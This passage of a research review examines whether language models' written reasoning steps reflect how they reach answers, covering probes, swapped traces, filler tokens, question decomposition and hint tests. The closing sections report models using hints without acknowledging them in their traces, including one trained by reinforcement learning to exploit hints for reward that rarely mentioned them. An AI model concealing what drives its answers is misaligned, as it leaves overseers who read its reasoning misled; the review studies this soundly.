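Partway through training, the networks often gave a correct answer after a wrong trace. Pengmei and colleagues measured the share of responses in which this happened. On comparison and sorting, the share was close to zero at first, rose as the network learned, and returned to near zero late in training. On harder problems, it rose higher and took longer to fall. They call the middle period a phase of unfaithfulness, in which the network has found a shortcut to the answer, and they caution against treating written traces as explanations.

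If they are right, the cover hypothesis could be true of a network early in training and false later. But the gap measures whether traces are valid, and an invalid trace can still be faithful. Suppose three entities have heights of 12, 15 and 9, and the network writes 12, 16 and 9. It will correctly choose the second entity even if it relies entirely on what it wrote. A network that guesses will also be right a third of the time, whatever its trace contains. To show that the networks were taking a shortcut, a researcher would need to edit the written values during this phase and see whether the answers changed to match.

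### Clearer answers but a less clear route to them

Pengmei and colleagues then looked for the final answer inside the comparison networks, using a linear probe at every layer. In the answer-only network, the probe failed in the early layers, improved through the middle ones and worked best near the output. In the network trained with steps, it worked well at every layer. They attribute this to the problem becoming much simpler once the values are in the text.

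The offloading hypothesis predicts this result, because the pass that produces the answer has less left to do. The two networks had similar accuracy on this task in the runs with the most data, so a difference in skill is less likely to explain the result. However, the result does not completely rule out cover, since the network might have worked out the answer before it wrote any values. Probing the network at the end of the question, before the trace begins, would help settle this.

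Causal tracing showed that in the answer-only networks for comparison and sorting, the answer clearly depended on activity at particular tokens, mostly in layers 1 to 7. In the networks trained with steps, no clear pattern linked individual tokens to the answer. By this measure, training on steps made the networks' internal computation harder to understand.

One possible reason is that the network trained with steps can get each value from two sources, either by reading it from the trace or by looking it up again from the entity's name in the question. If a researcher disturbs one source, the other may be enough to keep the answer the same. Disturbing both at once would test this. If the answer then changed, the network would be using the values after all, and single-token tests would miss this because they leave the other source intact.

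The exception was composition, where the network trained with steps depended strongly on particular tokens in its middle and upper layers, in an order that matched the chain of relations. The answer-only network scored zero on this task, so there was no successful answer-only network to compare it with. Pengmei and colleagues conclude that steps guide the network to a suitable structure for each task. But the task itself may determine how clear the pattern looks, since each step in a chain depends on one earlier result, while a comparison depends on all the values at once.

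### Learning the parts before the whole

In the experiments so far, the network trained with steps makes extra passes before it answers. *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning* (Lee, Lampinen and colleagues, 2025) avoided this difference. Some of its networks saw examples of each subtask just before examples of the full task, then had to solve the full task in a single pass. This isn't decomposition training in the strict sense, because the networks never wrote an intermediate value.

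The full task was to compute b raised to the power aˣ, modulo 59. Each input had 24 examples, which gave x and the result but not a or b. The network had to infer a and b from these examples without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. In one "curriculum" version, the first ten examples showed aˣ, the next ten showed bˣ, and the last four showed the full task. In the control version, all 24 showed the full task.

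The control network also trained on single exponentials, but in separate inputs. Both eight-layer networks therefore trained on the same kinds of examples with the same weight, but they differed in whether the parts and the whole appeared in the same input. Lee and colleagues tested both networks on pairs of a and b that had not appeared together in training.

It was important that Lee and colleagues gave both networks the simpler problems, because simple problems can help even without written steps. Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, studied problems that chain k operations. They proved that a broad class of learning methods, often used as a stand-in for gradient descent, needs data or computation that grows exponentially with k when the training data contains only full-length problems. When the data also includes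 shorter problems, gradient descent can learn the task efficiently.

The same proof suggests that a network's own decomposition may differ from a person's. It describes a transformer that needs only log₂ k + 1 layers for k operations, because each layer after the first joins pairs of chains into chains twice as long. Eight operations would take four layers. The network would compute the results of two, four and then eight operations, and would skip most of the intermediate results that a person would write down.

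### Intermediate values in a single pass

Both of Lee and colleagues' networks became accurate at the full task, but the curriculum network made fewer mistakes. It also often answered the first full question correctly, before it had seen any examples of the full task with those values of a and b. The control network could only guess at its first question because it had no information about a or b.

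Linear probes could recover both b and the intermediate value of aˣ from the curriculum network while it solved the full task, most clearly in layers 5 and 6, before the final answer was ready. The same values were much harder to recover from the control network. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored almost zero, so the probes had not simply memorised their training data.

The intermediate value differs from the answer to the subtask. Suppose a = 2, b = 6 and x = 6, so aˣ is 64. The answer to the subtask is 64 modulo 59, which is 5. In the full task, 64 is the exponent of 6, and powers of 6 modulo 59 repeat every 58 steps, so the exponent reduces to 64 modulo 58, which is 6. The correct answer is 6⁶ modulo 59, which is 46, whereas an exponent of 5 would give 47. A network that used its subtask answer as the exponent would therefore often be wrong. The probe found the value modulo 58, which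 suggests that the network had learned a version of the first step suited to the full task, rather than reusing the subtask it had practised.

Of the three experiments, this one comes closest to the carry-over prediction that intermediate values will be clearer even when the model answers directly. But the networks had different inputs when the researchers probed them. The curriculum network had just seen ten examples of bˣ, so it could have worked out b and kept it available. The intermediate value aˣ is better evidence, because it changes with every x and a linear probe would struggle to compute it from a and x alone.

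Lee and colleagues also gave the curriculum network mismatched subtasks, in which the examples of single exponentials used a different pair of numbers from the full task. Networks with four or eight examples of the full task failed completely and didn't improve as they saw more of them. They clearly depended on the subtask examples and had no other way to solve the task. It would be useful to know whether their wrong answers were the right ones for the a and b in the subtask examples. If so, that would be strong evidence that the networks combined the two parts as expected.

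### A gradual shift between two methods

The curriculum network relied less on the subtasks when it had more examples of the full task. Lee and colleagues kept the total at 24 examples and varied the mix from 10 of each subtask and 4 of the full task to 4 of each subtask and 16 of the full task.

With 16 examples of the full task, the probes could read the intermediate values at the first full question, but the values then faded to about the level of the control network. The network seemed to combine the subtasks when it had no examples of the full task, and to switch to learning the full task directly once it had some. It also recovered slightly from mismatched subtasks. With eight examples of the full task, the values stayed readable throughout, and with four they were even clearer. Lee and colleagues conclude that networks can mix the two methods in different proportions.

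The number of full-task examples also changed the order of learning. With four, the network learned the subtasks first and the full task soon afterwards. With 16, it learned to solve the full task from examples before it learned the subtasks, and could answer the first question only later.

So the same subtasks can shape a network's internal computation strongly or only slightly, depending on whether the network has an easier way to reduce its errors. But the number of full-task examples may not be the only cause. As that number rose from four to 16, the number of examples of each subtask fell from ten to four, which made a and b harder to identify. In a version of the task modulo 41, networks with fewer than 11 examples of each subtask did not learn to solve the subtasks. Adding full-task examples while keeping the number of subtask examples fixed would separate the two effects.

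### Comparing the three experiments

In all three experiments, training with steps or subtasks changed both how the network computed its answer and how often it was right. These changes do not all support the same hypothesis.

| Experiment | Passes from question to answer | Main finding in the network trained with steps or subtasks | Hypothesis it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Two | The second pass uses the written bridge entity and not the first fact | Offloading |
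| Pengmei and colleagues, comparison and sorting | Several | On comparison, the answer is readable at every layer; on both tasks, no clear tokens are responsible for it | Offloading, with cover possible early in training |
| Pengmei and colleagues, composition | Several | The answer depends on particular tokens in order | Offloading |
| Lee and colleagues, few full-task examples | One | Intermediate values are readable before the answer | Carry-over, in part |
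| Lee and colleagues, many full-task examples | One | Intermediate values are readable mainly at the first question | A mixture of carry-over and a direct method |

The evidence for offloading is strongest when the network writes out its steps. Each pass then has less to do, and the same weights can serve for every step. The strongest evidence for carry-over comes from the experiment in which the network had to do everything in one pass. This difference may arise because a network that can write an intermediate value in the text has little need to compute the next step in the same pass, while one that has to answer at once must hold the value internally.

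The experiments also differ in how well they separate the effect of steps from the effect of accuracy. On out-of-distribution composition questions, accuracy is a confound because the answer-only networks scored zero. It is less of a confound in the comparison task and the nested exponentials, where both kinds of network did well. None of the three experiments included a control with meaningless steps. For two-hop questions, Wang and colleagues' network with shared weights partly makes up for the missing control, since it shows that a network can learn to chain unfamiliar facts without steps if it can use the same weights twice.

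Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their probes provide only correlational evidence and suggest path patching as a next step. Testing whether a network uses separate parts for separate steps would also require a different task. Both steps in a two-hop question are lookups, and both steps in a nested exponential are exponentials, so a network could use the same part for both. Comparison and sorting combine two different operations, looking up values and putting them in order. A researcher could disable the weights that matter most for lookups in Pengmei and colleagues' networks, supply the correct values in the text, and see whether the network trained with steps can still sort them.

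## Replacing the steps with wrong or scrambled ones

If decomposition training works by teaching a procedure, it should lose most of its benefit when the steps don't fit the problem. The meaningless-steps control tests this by pairing each question and its correct answer with steps from a different problem. If accuracy falls to the level of answer-only training, the content of the steps mattered. If accuracy stays high, the extra tokens or training signal must have been enough to produce the benefit. The network must then be computing the answer without using the steps it writes, as the cover hypothesis predicts.

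The test is most informative on problems where a program can check every step the model writes. Researchers have run it on two such kinds of problem, mazes and synthetic school mathematics, and the results differed.

### Mazes with another maze's steps

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. The steps were traces of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps an "open list" of cells to explore next. For each cell it records g, the number of moves from the start, and h, the distance to the goal if there were no walls. With the goal at (8, 3), a cell at (2, 10) has h = 6 + 7 = 13. A* repeatedly takes the cell with the lowest g + h off the list, marks it as closed and adds its free neighbours, until it closes the goal. Each line of a trace records one cell that A* added or closed, with its coordinates,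 g and h.

A program checks a trace by replaying it and keeping its own copy of the lists. It rejects the trace if any line makes an invalid step, such as closing a cell that isn't on the open list or adding a wall. It also rejects the trace if the search leads to a different path from the model's answer. The program checks the answer separately. A path is correct if every move goes to a free neighbouring cell and the last one reaches the goal, even if a shorter path exists.

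The networks had about 380 million parameters and were trained from scratch on 500,000 mazes. One was trained on correct paths alone, another with a valid trace before each path, and a third with a trace from a different maze before each correct path. Wilson's algorithm, which produces mazes without loops, generated all the training mazes, but the tests also included other kinds.

| Test mazes | Paths only | Valid traces | Traces from other mazes |
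|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson (as in training) | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Kruskal (no loops) | 6.9% | 83.2% | 85.0% |
| Depth-first (no loops, long corridors) | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Drunkard's walk (open caves) | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The network trained on swapped traces did about as well as the one trained on valid traces, and far better than the one trained on paths alone. None of the traces it produced were valid. Most began by closing a cell that wasn't on the open list or by exploring a wall, as a search of a different maze would.

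The researchers repeated the comparison with networks trained on mazes with randomly placed walls. On new mazes of that type, the network trained on valid traces found a path in 56.2% of mazes, and the one trained on swapped traces did so in 89.1%. With different starting weights, the gap was smaller but still large, at 64.9% against 86.8%. They don't report results for a network trained only on paths for these mazes, so we can't tell how much the swapped traces helped.

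This shows that a network can write steps that have nothing to do with the problem and still solve it, so written steps can hide a different internal computation. But the network trained on valid traces may still have used its steps. On Wilson mazes, 97.7% of its correct paths came with a valid trace, and two networks with similar accuracy can work in different ways.

Swapping only some of the traces did more harm than swapping all of them. In a smaller experiment with 50,000 mazes, networks trained with a quarter, half or three quarters of the traces swapped solved 60% to 65% of Wilson mazes, fewer than networks trained with none or all of them swapped. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistent traces matter more than correct ones. A network trained only on irrelevant traces can learn to disregard them, but one trained on a mixture can't separate the relevant traces from the irrelevant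 ones. This may also explain why a small share of wrong bridge entities hurt performance on two-hop questions so much in Yao and colleagues' experiment.

### Better answers with less valid steps

Valmeekam and colleagues then trained the networks further with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model makes several attempts at each problem and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The score depended on the path, not the trace.

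The network trained on valid traces for random-wall mazes improved from 56.2% to 89.1% accuracy on that type of maze, but the share of its correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The equivalent network for Wilson mazes improved from 79.9% to 89.6%, and about 98% of its correct paths still had valid traces. The reason for the difference is unclear, though the random-wall network made more invalid traces to begin with, so training had more of them to reinforce. The network trained on swapped Wilson traces improved more than the one trained on valid Wilson traces, from 83.3% to 99.5%, and still wrote no valid traces.

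Harder problems also weakened the link between steps and answers. Valmeekam and colleagues trained a network on traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. On new mazes in that range, 87.9% of its correct paths had valid traces. On mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, 51.8% did, and accuracy fell from 67.8% to 16.2%.

A network that had learned A* itself would produce longer traces for mazes that need more searching. For the network trained on Wilson mazes, the rank correlation between the length of its traces and the length of A*'s was 0.98 on other Wilson mazes but 0.02 on random-wall mazes.

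### Word problems with a known structure

The synthetic word problems in *Physics of Language Models*, called iGSM, allow the same checks on arithmetic. A program generates each problem from a graph showing which quantities depend on which, then describes the graph in English sentences in random order. All arithmetic is modulo 23.

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example problem. Each manatee has 18 ilea, a part of the intestine, and a salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. An estuary has 2 walruses. The question is how many organs the salt marsh has, modulo 23. The marsh has 21 manatees, so each manatee has 21 glands and 21 + 18 = 39 organs, which is 16 modulo 23. The marsh therefore has 21 × 16 = 336 organs, which is 14 modulo 23. The solver has to ignore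 the walruses and work out the number of organs per manatee, which the problem doesn't mention.

In *Physics of Language Models*, a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 learned from problems with up to 15 operations, whose solutions contain only the quantities that the question requires. It solved 99% of new problems of that kind and many longer ones, and it hardly ever calculated anything unnecessary. To avoid unnecessary steps, it would have to work out which quantities matter before writing the first one.

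Probes suggest that the model had worked out which quantities it needed before it began writing the solution. The researchers cut the text off at the end of the question, added the name of one quantity, and trained a linear probe to predict whether the solution required it. They froze the model except for a small adjustment to its input layer. The probe was right 99.8% of the time on problems with 15 operations and 94.7% of the time on problems with 23. It did much worse on a network with random weights.

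In a 20-layer model, probes on the early layers were accurate mainly for quantities close to the question in the chain of dependencies, and probes on later layers were accurate for more distant ones. This suggests that the network worked backwards from the question, layer by layer. The probes also helped explain the model's mistakes, because when it wrote an unnecessary quantity, the probe had usually classified that quantity as necessary.

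This is some of the best evidence of ordered computation inside a model trained on steps, but it isn't quite what the carry-over hypothesis predicts. The solutions never show how to choose the relevant quantities, so the model developed a procedure that its training steps left out. *Physics of Language Models* notes that the model would need less depth if the solutions spelled out this planning. That would be closer to offloading. The experiment also has no answer-only model for comparison. Such a model would need to identify the same quantities, so the probe might work on it too.

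### Right answers after invalid steps

Puduppully and colleagues trained new models with the same recipe and checked traces and answers separately. Their program checks that each step uses the quantities the problem prescribes, that every symbol was defined earlier, and that the arithmetic is right. They trained the model in the table only on valid traces with no unnecessary steps.

| Operations in the problem | Correct answers | Share of correct answers with an invalid trace |
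|---|---|---|
| 15 (the longest in training) | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

A correct answer is therefore much weaker evidence of a valid derivation when the problem is longer than those in training. On problems with 23 operations, 750 correct answers had invalid traces. A reader could find the fault in 366 of these from the trace alone, usually because the program couldn't parse the trace. The faults in the other 384 showed up only when the program compared the traces with the problem.

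The details of these results are evidence against cover. In 377 of those 384 traces, a step used the wrong quantity. In 234 of these, the mistake didn't change the value, for instance because the wrong quantity and the right one were both 0. In another 119, the model later multiplied the wrong value by zero. So in most of these traces the correct answer followed from the numbers the model had written, which means the traces could be faithful even though they were invalid.

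Trace validity also remained a good predictor of accuracy. In Puduppully and colleagues' counts for 23 operations, the answer was right after 94% of valid traces and 32% of invalid ones. The difference would probably have been smaller if the model had ignored its steps, although harder problems could make both the trace and the answer worse.

### Leaving out unnecessary steps

Puduppully and colleagues also question whether short solutions are evidence of planning. In every training problem, the quantity to find is the last one in the chain of dependencies. A model that always works toward the end of the chain would therefore seem to choose the right quantities even if it ignored the question.

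To separate the two, they kept the text of each problem but asked about a different quantity. For the manatee problem, they might ask only for the number of salivary glands. Among correct answers to problems with 20 operations, the share with at least one unnecessary step rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. In problems with more irrelevant sentences, the share rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Between 89% and 97% of the unnecessary quantities came from the chain for the original question, so the model had partly learned to follow that chain.

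Puduppully and colleagues conclude that the short solutions come from how the questions are posed. This seems too strong, because over 90% of the correct solutions to the new questions still had no unnecessary steps. The model seems to select quantities for the question it gets, with a bias toward the kind of question it trained on. The probes in *Physics of Language Models* show a similar weakness. Their accuracy at identifying the necessary quantities fell from 99.8% to 93.4% on problems generated with 15 operations when the researchers changed the question.

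Another model was trained on solutions that calculated every quantity in the problem, including those the question didn't require. On problems with 15 operations, it wrote an average of 2.5 of the 2.7 possible unnecessary quantities, so it had barely learned to select the relevant ones. Two models trained this way still got 67% and 69% of problems right at 23 operations, compared with 47% to 59% for three models trained on minimal solutions. A model can therefore do well on these problems without choosing the relevant quantities in advance.

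### Swapped and shuffled steps in word problems

Puduppully and colleagues repeated the swapping experiment on iGSM. They also shuffled some traces by merging the first part of each solution into a single block, putting its tokens in random order, and leaving the rest intact. The table shows the accuracy of the final answers. A model that always answers 0 would score about 15%.

| Steps in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
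|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| All sentences shuffled | 66.6% | 4.8% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| From another problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

Training on steps from other problems was slightly worse than training without steps. The 81.7% average looks high because most of the problems were short. The model trained on swapped steps solved every problem with four operations but only 37% of those with ten, compared with 58% for the model trained without steps. In two of the published examples, one about fish bones and one about reptiles, the swapped-steps model wrote almost the same few lines about canned peas and canned broth and then gave the correct answer, so the content of the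 steps did not produce those answers.

Light shuffling destroys very little, which may explain why it seems to give the opposite result. The model matched the one trained on valid steps even though none of its traces passed the check. The first step of a valid solution can't depend on an earlier one, so it often copies a number from the problem, and the shuffled block keeps its numbers. In one example with 30% shuffling, the model wrote an unreadable block and then used two correct values from it in the readable steps that followed. In another, it took the wrong value from the block, and the error carried through to the answer. So the model could use steps that a person couldn't read. Its accuracy fell as the readable part got shorter.

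### Why the two domains differ

A model trained on irrelevant steps can solve both mazes and word problems. In mazes, training on these steps gives most of the improvement over answer-only training, but in word problems it gives none.

Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how many calculations depend on one another. The unfamiliar mazes had a new layout but the same grid size, whereas the harder word problems had longer chains of operations. Irrelevant steps can't store an intermediate result for the next calculation, so a network would run out of layers on a long chain. This fits the sharp fall in accuracy on longer word problems, but it doesn't explain why swapped traces raised accuracy from 10% to 83% on familiar mazes.

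Part of the reason may be that the answer to a word problem is one number, while a path through a maze consists of many moves. The model writes the path over many forward passes and can use each move to help choose the next, so it can still work in steps after an irrelevant trace. But the network trained only on paths could do this too, and it still failed on 90% of Wilson mazes.

Another possibility is that the swapped traces taught that network about grids. Each trace provides over a thousand tokens of training signal about coordinates, neighbours and distances, and these follow the same rules in every maze. A model that already understood grids would then gain much less. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model from Alibaba, on 50,000 mazes, and the benefit of swapped traces disappeared:

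| Test mazes | Paths only | Valid traces | Traces from other mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson (as in training) | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Depth-first | 78.2% | 99.3% | 76.6% |
| Drunkard's walk | 61.5% | 53.4% | 38.1% |

On all three types of maze, the model trained only on paths did at least as well as the one trained on swapped traces. On depth-first mazes, valid traces helped by 21 percentage points and swapped ones didn't help at all, as in iGSM. The researchers describe these results as largely consistent with their earlier ones because the swapped-trace model did far better than Qwen3-8B without fine-tuning, but the path-only model is the relevant comparison. The large benefit from swapped traces that they found earlier may therefore be specific to networks that learn mazes from scratch. The researchers acknowledge that Qwen3-8B may also have seen mazes in pretraining.

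Training a model on filler tokens would help decide between these explanations. If a network trained from scratch with rows of dots as long as the traces also reached around 80% accuracy, extra passes would be enough to explain the gain. If it didn't, the training signal would be the more likely cause.

### What filler tokens can replace

In 2023, researchers found that filler tokens didn't improve the answers of either of two leading models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5. In 2024, Pfau and colleagues showed that transformers can learn to use filler tokens, by training small ones to solve 3SUM with rows of dots.

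They also tested an easier task, counting the pairs in a list that add up to zero modulo 10. The numbers were encoded, and the information needed to decode them came only at the end of the list. The best runs scored 95.1% with written steps, 93.6% with filler and 78.7% with neither.

To confirm that useful computation took place at the filler dots, Pfau and colleagues froze all but the last attention layer of a network trained on 3SUM, then retrained that layer to answer with access to only some of the dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots available and reached 98% with 60% of them. On problems easy enough to solve without filler, 2% of the dots were enough.

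Dots support only parallel calculations. When a model writes a result as a token, the next pass can use it from the first layer onwards. If the model instead computes a result in layer 5 at a dot, without writing it out, later tokens can use it only from layer 6 onwards. The number of layers therefore limits the length of a chain of calculations, no matter how many dots there are. The same limit applies to steps from another problem, which is consistent with their failure on long word problems.

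### Wrong steps in pretrained models

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, tested training on wrong steps for reading-comprehension questions. The correct steps were to identify the type of question and then find the relevant fact in the text. The wrong version gave an incorrect type and an incorrect fact but kept the correct answer. They fine-tuned models on three sets of questions: CoTemp (events that overlap in time), MARCO (real search queries) and bAbI (simple reasoning puzzles).

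| Questions and model | Answers only | Correct steps | Wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| CoTemp, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| CoTemp, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

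Training on wrong steps beat training on correct ones in three of the seven comparisons. Bhambri and colleagues take this as evidence that correct steps don't reliably lead to correct answers. However, correct steps clearly improved on answer-only training only for Qwen3-1.7B on MARCO, so there was usually no benefit to lose by making the steps wrong. A pretrained model can probably find a fact in a short passage without writing anything first.

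On CoTemp, the two smaller models trained on wrong facts still wrote the right fact in their steps 57% and 74% of the time, so either some of the training facts were right or the scoring was lenient.

Bhambri and colleagues also asked 100 people to rate different kinds of trace. The raters found the correct two-step traces easiest to follow and long traces from DeepSeek's R1 model hardest. Yet most of the models did best on CoTemp when trained on the R1 traces, so the traces that are easiest to read aren't necessarily the most useful for training.

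Experiments on longer reasoning seem to give even stronger evidence that correctness doesn't matter. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) split about 48,000 solutions to math problems into correct and incorrect ones and fine-tuned separate models on each group. The incorrect solutions produced most of the improvement that the correct ones did. *Hint Tuning* (2026) argues that solutions with wrong answers can still teach a model to break problems down and check its work. In *Shape of Thought* (2025), model-written solutions with wrong final answers could be better for training than correct solutions written by people. The paper suggests this is because the model-written solutions are closer to the text the model would produce anyway.

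But these solutions are labeled incorrect only because their final answers are wrong, and a long solution with one mistake can contain many valid steps. Unlike a swapped trace, it also fits the problem it accompanies. These experiments therefore show that models can learn from solutions that contain errors, but they don't show that the content of the steps is irrelevant.

### Outputs are not internal computation

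Puduppully and colleagues limit their claims because their experiments only compare the text a model writes with the correct solution. They don't measure whether that text records the computation behind the answer, so a model that writes an invalid trace may still have done useful reasoning internally.

Filler tokens clearly show that a model can compute intermediate values in order even when the text is meaningless. Brauer and colleagues found that DeepSeek V3's accuracy on small systems of equations rose from 31% to 61% when filler came before the answer, although the model had no special training on filler. Using the logit lens, they found the intermediate values at the filler tokens, in the same order through the layers as when the model answered immediately.

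Brauer and colleagues then replaced the stored activity at the dots with activity from a similar problem that had a different intermediate value. On average, the other problem's answer rose from about 236th to 15th in the model's ranking of possible answers. The model's answer changed in 35% of cases, but it became the other problem's answer in only 6%. The activity at the dots therefore influenced the answer, even though the dots themselves contained no information about the problem.

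Models trained on swapped traces could be similar internally to those trained on valid ones. When the iGSM model writes about canned peas and then correctly answers a question about reptiles, it may have calculated the reptile quantities in order while writing the irrelevant text, or used some other method. To find out, a researcher could probe for those quantities at each token and replace the activations where they appear. If the same ordered values appeared in models trained on valid steps, swapped steps and no steps, they would more likely come from the task than from decomposition training.

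## Testing whether written steps carry the answer in large language models

Puduppully and colleagues' small model could write about canned peas and then correctly answer a question about reptiles. Large language models might do something similar, which would matter to people who read the written steps to check the work. Training a large model several times with different kinds of steps is expensive, so most researchers test whether an already trained model's answer depends on the steps it wrote. These tests, like editing a trace, can provide evidence against the cover hypothesis but can't distinguish carry-over from offloading.

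### Subquestions in separate contexts

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of prompting a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model. In the ordinary method, the model reasoned step by step in free text. In chain-of-thought decomposition, it wrote subquestions and answered them one after another in the same text. In factored decomposition, which follows Ought's idea, it wrote a list of subquestions and answered each one in a fresh context, where it could not see the original question. It then inserted the answers into any later subquestions that needed them, and used all the subquestions and answers to answer the original question.

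One question was whether The Shins formed before Paramore. With fresh contexts, the run that answers "When was the band Paramore formed?" receives only those words, and it passes only its text answer, 2004, to the final run, not its internal activity. If the user has added "I think the answer is No", that remark can affect the date only by changing the wording of the subquestion. But the model still receives the original question when it writes the subquestions and when it gives the final answer, so bias can enter at either point. The final run can also produce an answer without using the ones it receives.

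The researchers used 300 questions from each of four sets, which tested combining several facts, working out unstated steps, elementary science and common misconceptions. To see whether the model relied on its reasoning, they cut the reasoning short or inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there. They also tried to bias the model by having the user suggest a wrong answer or by making A the correct option in every example in the prompt. The model did not mention these biases in the reasoning the researchers checked, so a drop in accuracy suggests that its reasoning left out something that affected its answers.

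| Measure | Ordinary steps | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, fresh contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that change after a mistake in the steps | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the steps short (higher means more reliance) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Accuracy change when the user suggests a wrong answer | −21.3 points | −29.1 points | −9.2 points |
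| Accuracy change when every example answer is A | −1.2 points | −2.8 points | +2.1 points |

The same model got 79.7% right when the prompt contained example answers without reasoning. With fresh contexts, the model therefore kept only about a third of the accuracy it gained from ordinary steps. Some subquestions made no sense without the original question, and the model sometimes repeated them without getting an answer.

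Writing subquestions accounted for most of the increase in sensitivity to mistakes, even when the model answered them in a single context. But this single-context format made the model more vulnerable to a user's wrong suggestion than ordinary steps did. One possible explanation for both results is that subquestions make the model rely more on what it has written but don't stop the suggestion from influencing what it writes. Answering each subquestion in a fresh context largely prevents this influence because the suggestion isn't in that context.

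All three methods used the same weights, so the results are about prompting and can't show that decomposition changed the network. Radhakrishnan and colleagues left open whether training a model to decompose questions would reduce the loss in accuracy.

### Hints that models leave out

The user's wrong suggestion serves as the hint in one kind of hint test. In these tests, a researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, and the researcher checks whether the trace mentions the hint's influence. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that such cues could change models' answers without appearing in their reasoning.

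The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains the logic of Turpin and colleagues' experiment. If a question could affect the answer only through the trace, two runs with the same trace should give the same answer. They compared runs whose traces all omitted the hint but whose answers differed. This keeps the traces only roughly the same, because two traces can both omit a hint and still argue for different options.

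Chen and colleagues ran a larger hint test in 2025 on two reasoning models, which are trained to write long traces before they answer. According to Young, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. A model that learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

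Young repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint, such as an expert's opinion or an answer placed in the question's metadata. Models acknowledged the hints at rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than size did. However, these rates are imprecise, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

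Training to write long traces may make models more likely to mention hints. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned one kind of hint 59% of the time, compared with 7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model. R1's rate was much lower for most other kinds of hint.

These results may be weak evidence about problems that require written steps. In Young's experiment, 300 of the 498 questions came from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, reports that written steps often make a negligible difference on tests like MMLU, with large gains mainly in mathematics and symbolic logic. A model that can choose an answer without its trace has little need to include a hint in the trace.

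### How a trace can pass on a hint it omits

A model may leave a hint out of its trace and still use the trace to choose its answer, since the hint might change the written reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a trace will always leave something out because it compresses a computation spread across the whole network.

To test this, they separated two effects of a hint. Let p be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer.

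direct effect = p(hinted question, original trace) − p(original question, original trace)

indirect effect = p(original question, trace written after the hint) − p(original question, original trace)

The direct effect is the change in p, the probability of the hinted answer, from adding the hint to the question while keeping the original trace. The indirect effect is the change in p from replacing the trace with one the model wrote after seeing a hint, while keeping the question free of hints. Suppose p is 0.10 with the original question and trace, 0.35 after adding only the hint, and 0.45 after changing only the trace. The direct effect is then 0.25 and the indirect effect is 0.35, so the new trace raises the probability of the hinted answer even when the question contains no hint.

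Zaman and Srivastava measured this in three models with three to eight billion parameters, using traces that did not mention the hint. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero in every model and on all three sets of questions, and it was often similar in size to the direct effect. When the hint was an answer in the metadata, the direct effect was generally larger.

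The answer depended partly on the text, which is evidence against the strict form of the cover hypothesis. But someone reading the trace would see arguments for the hinted option without learning that the hint had prompted them.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many traces for the same question. With 16 attempts and the professor's hint, the chance that Gemma-3-4b mentioned the hint at least once was close to 90%. The chance stayed below 50% for the other two models, and extra attempts made little difference for the other two kinds of hint. Zaman and Srivastava take the increase as a sign that many single traces are incomplete rather than unfaithful. But one mention in 16 attempts doesn't establish that the other 15 traces were accurate in what they did include.

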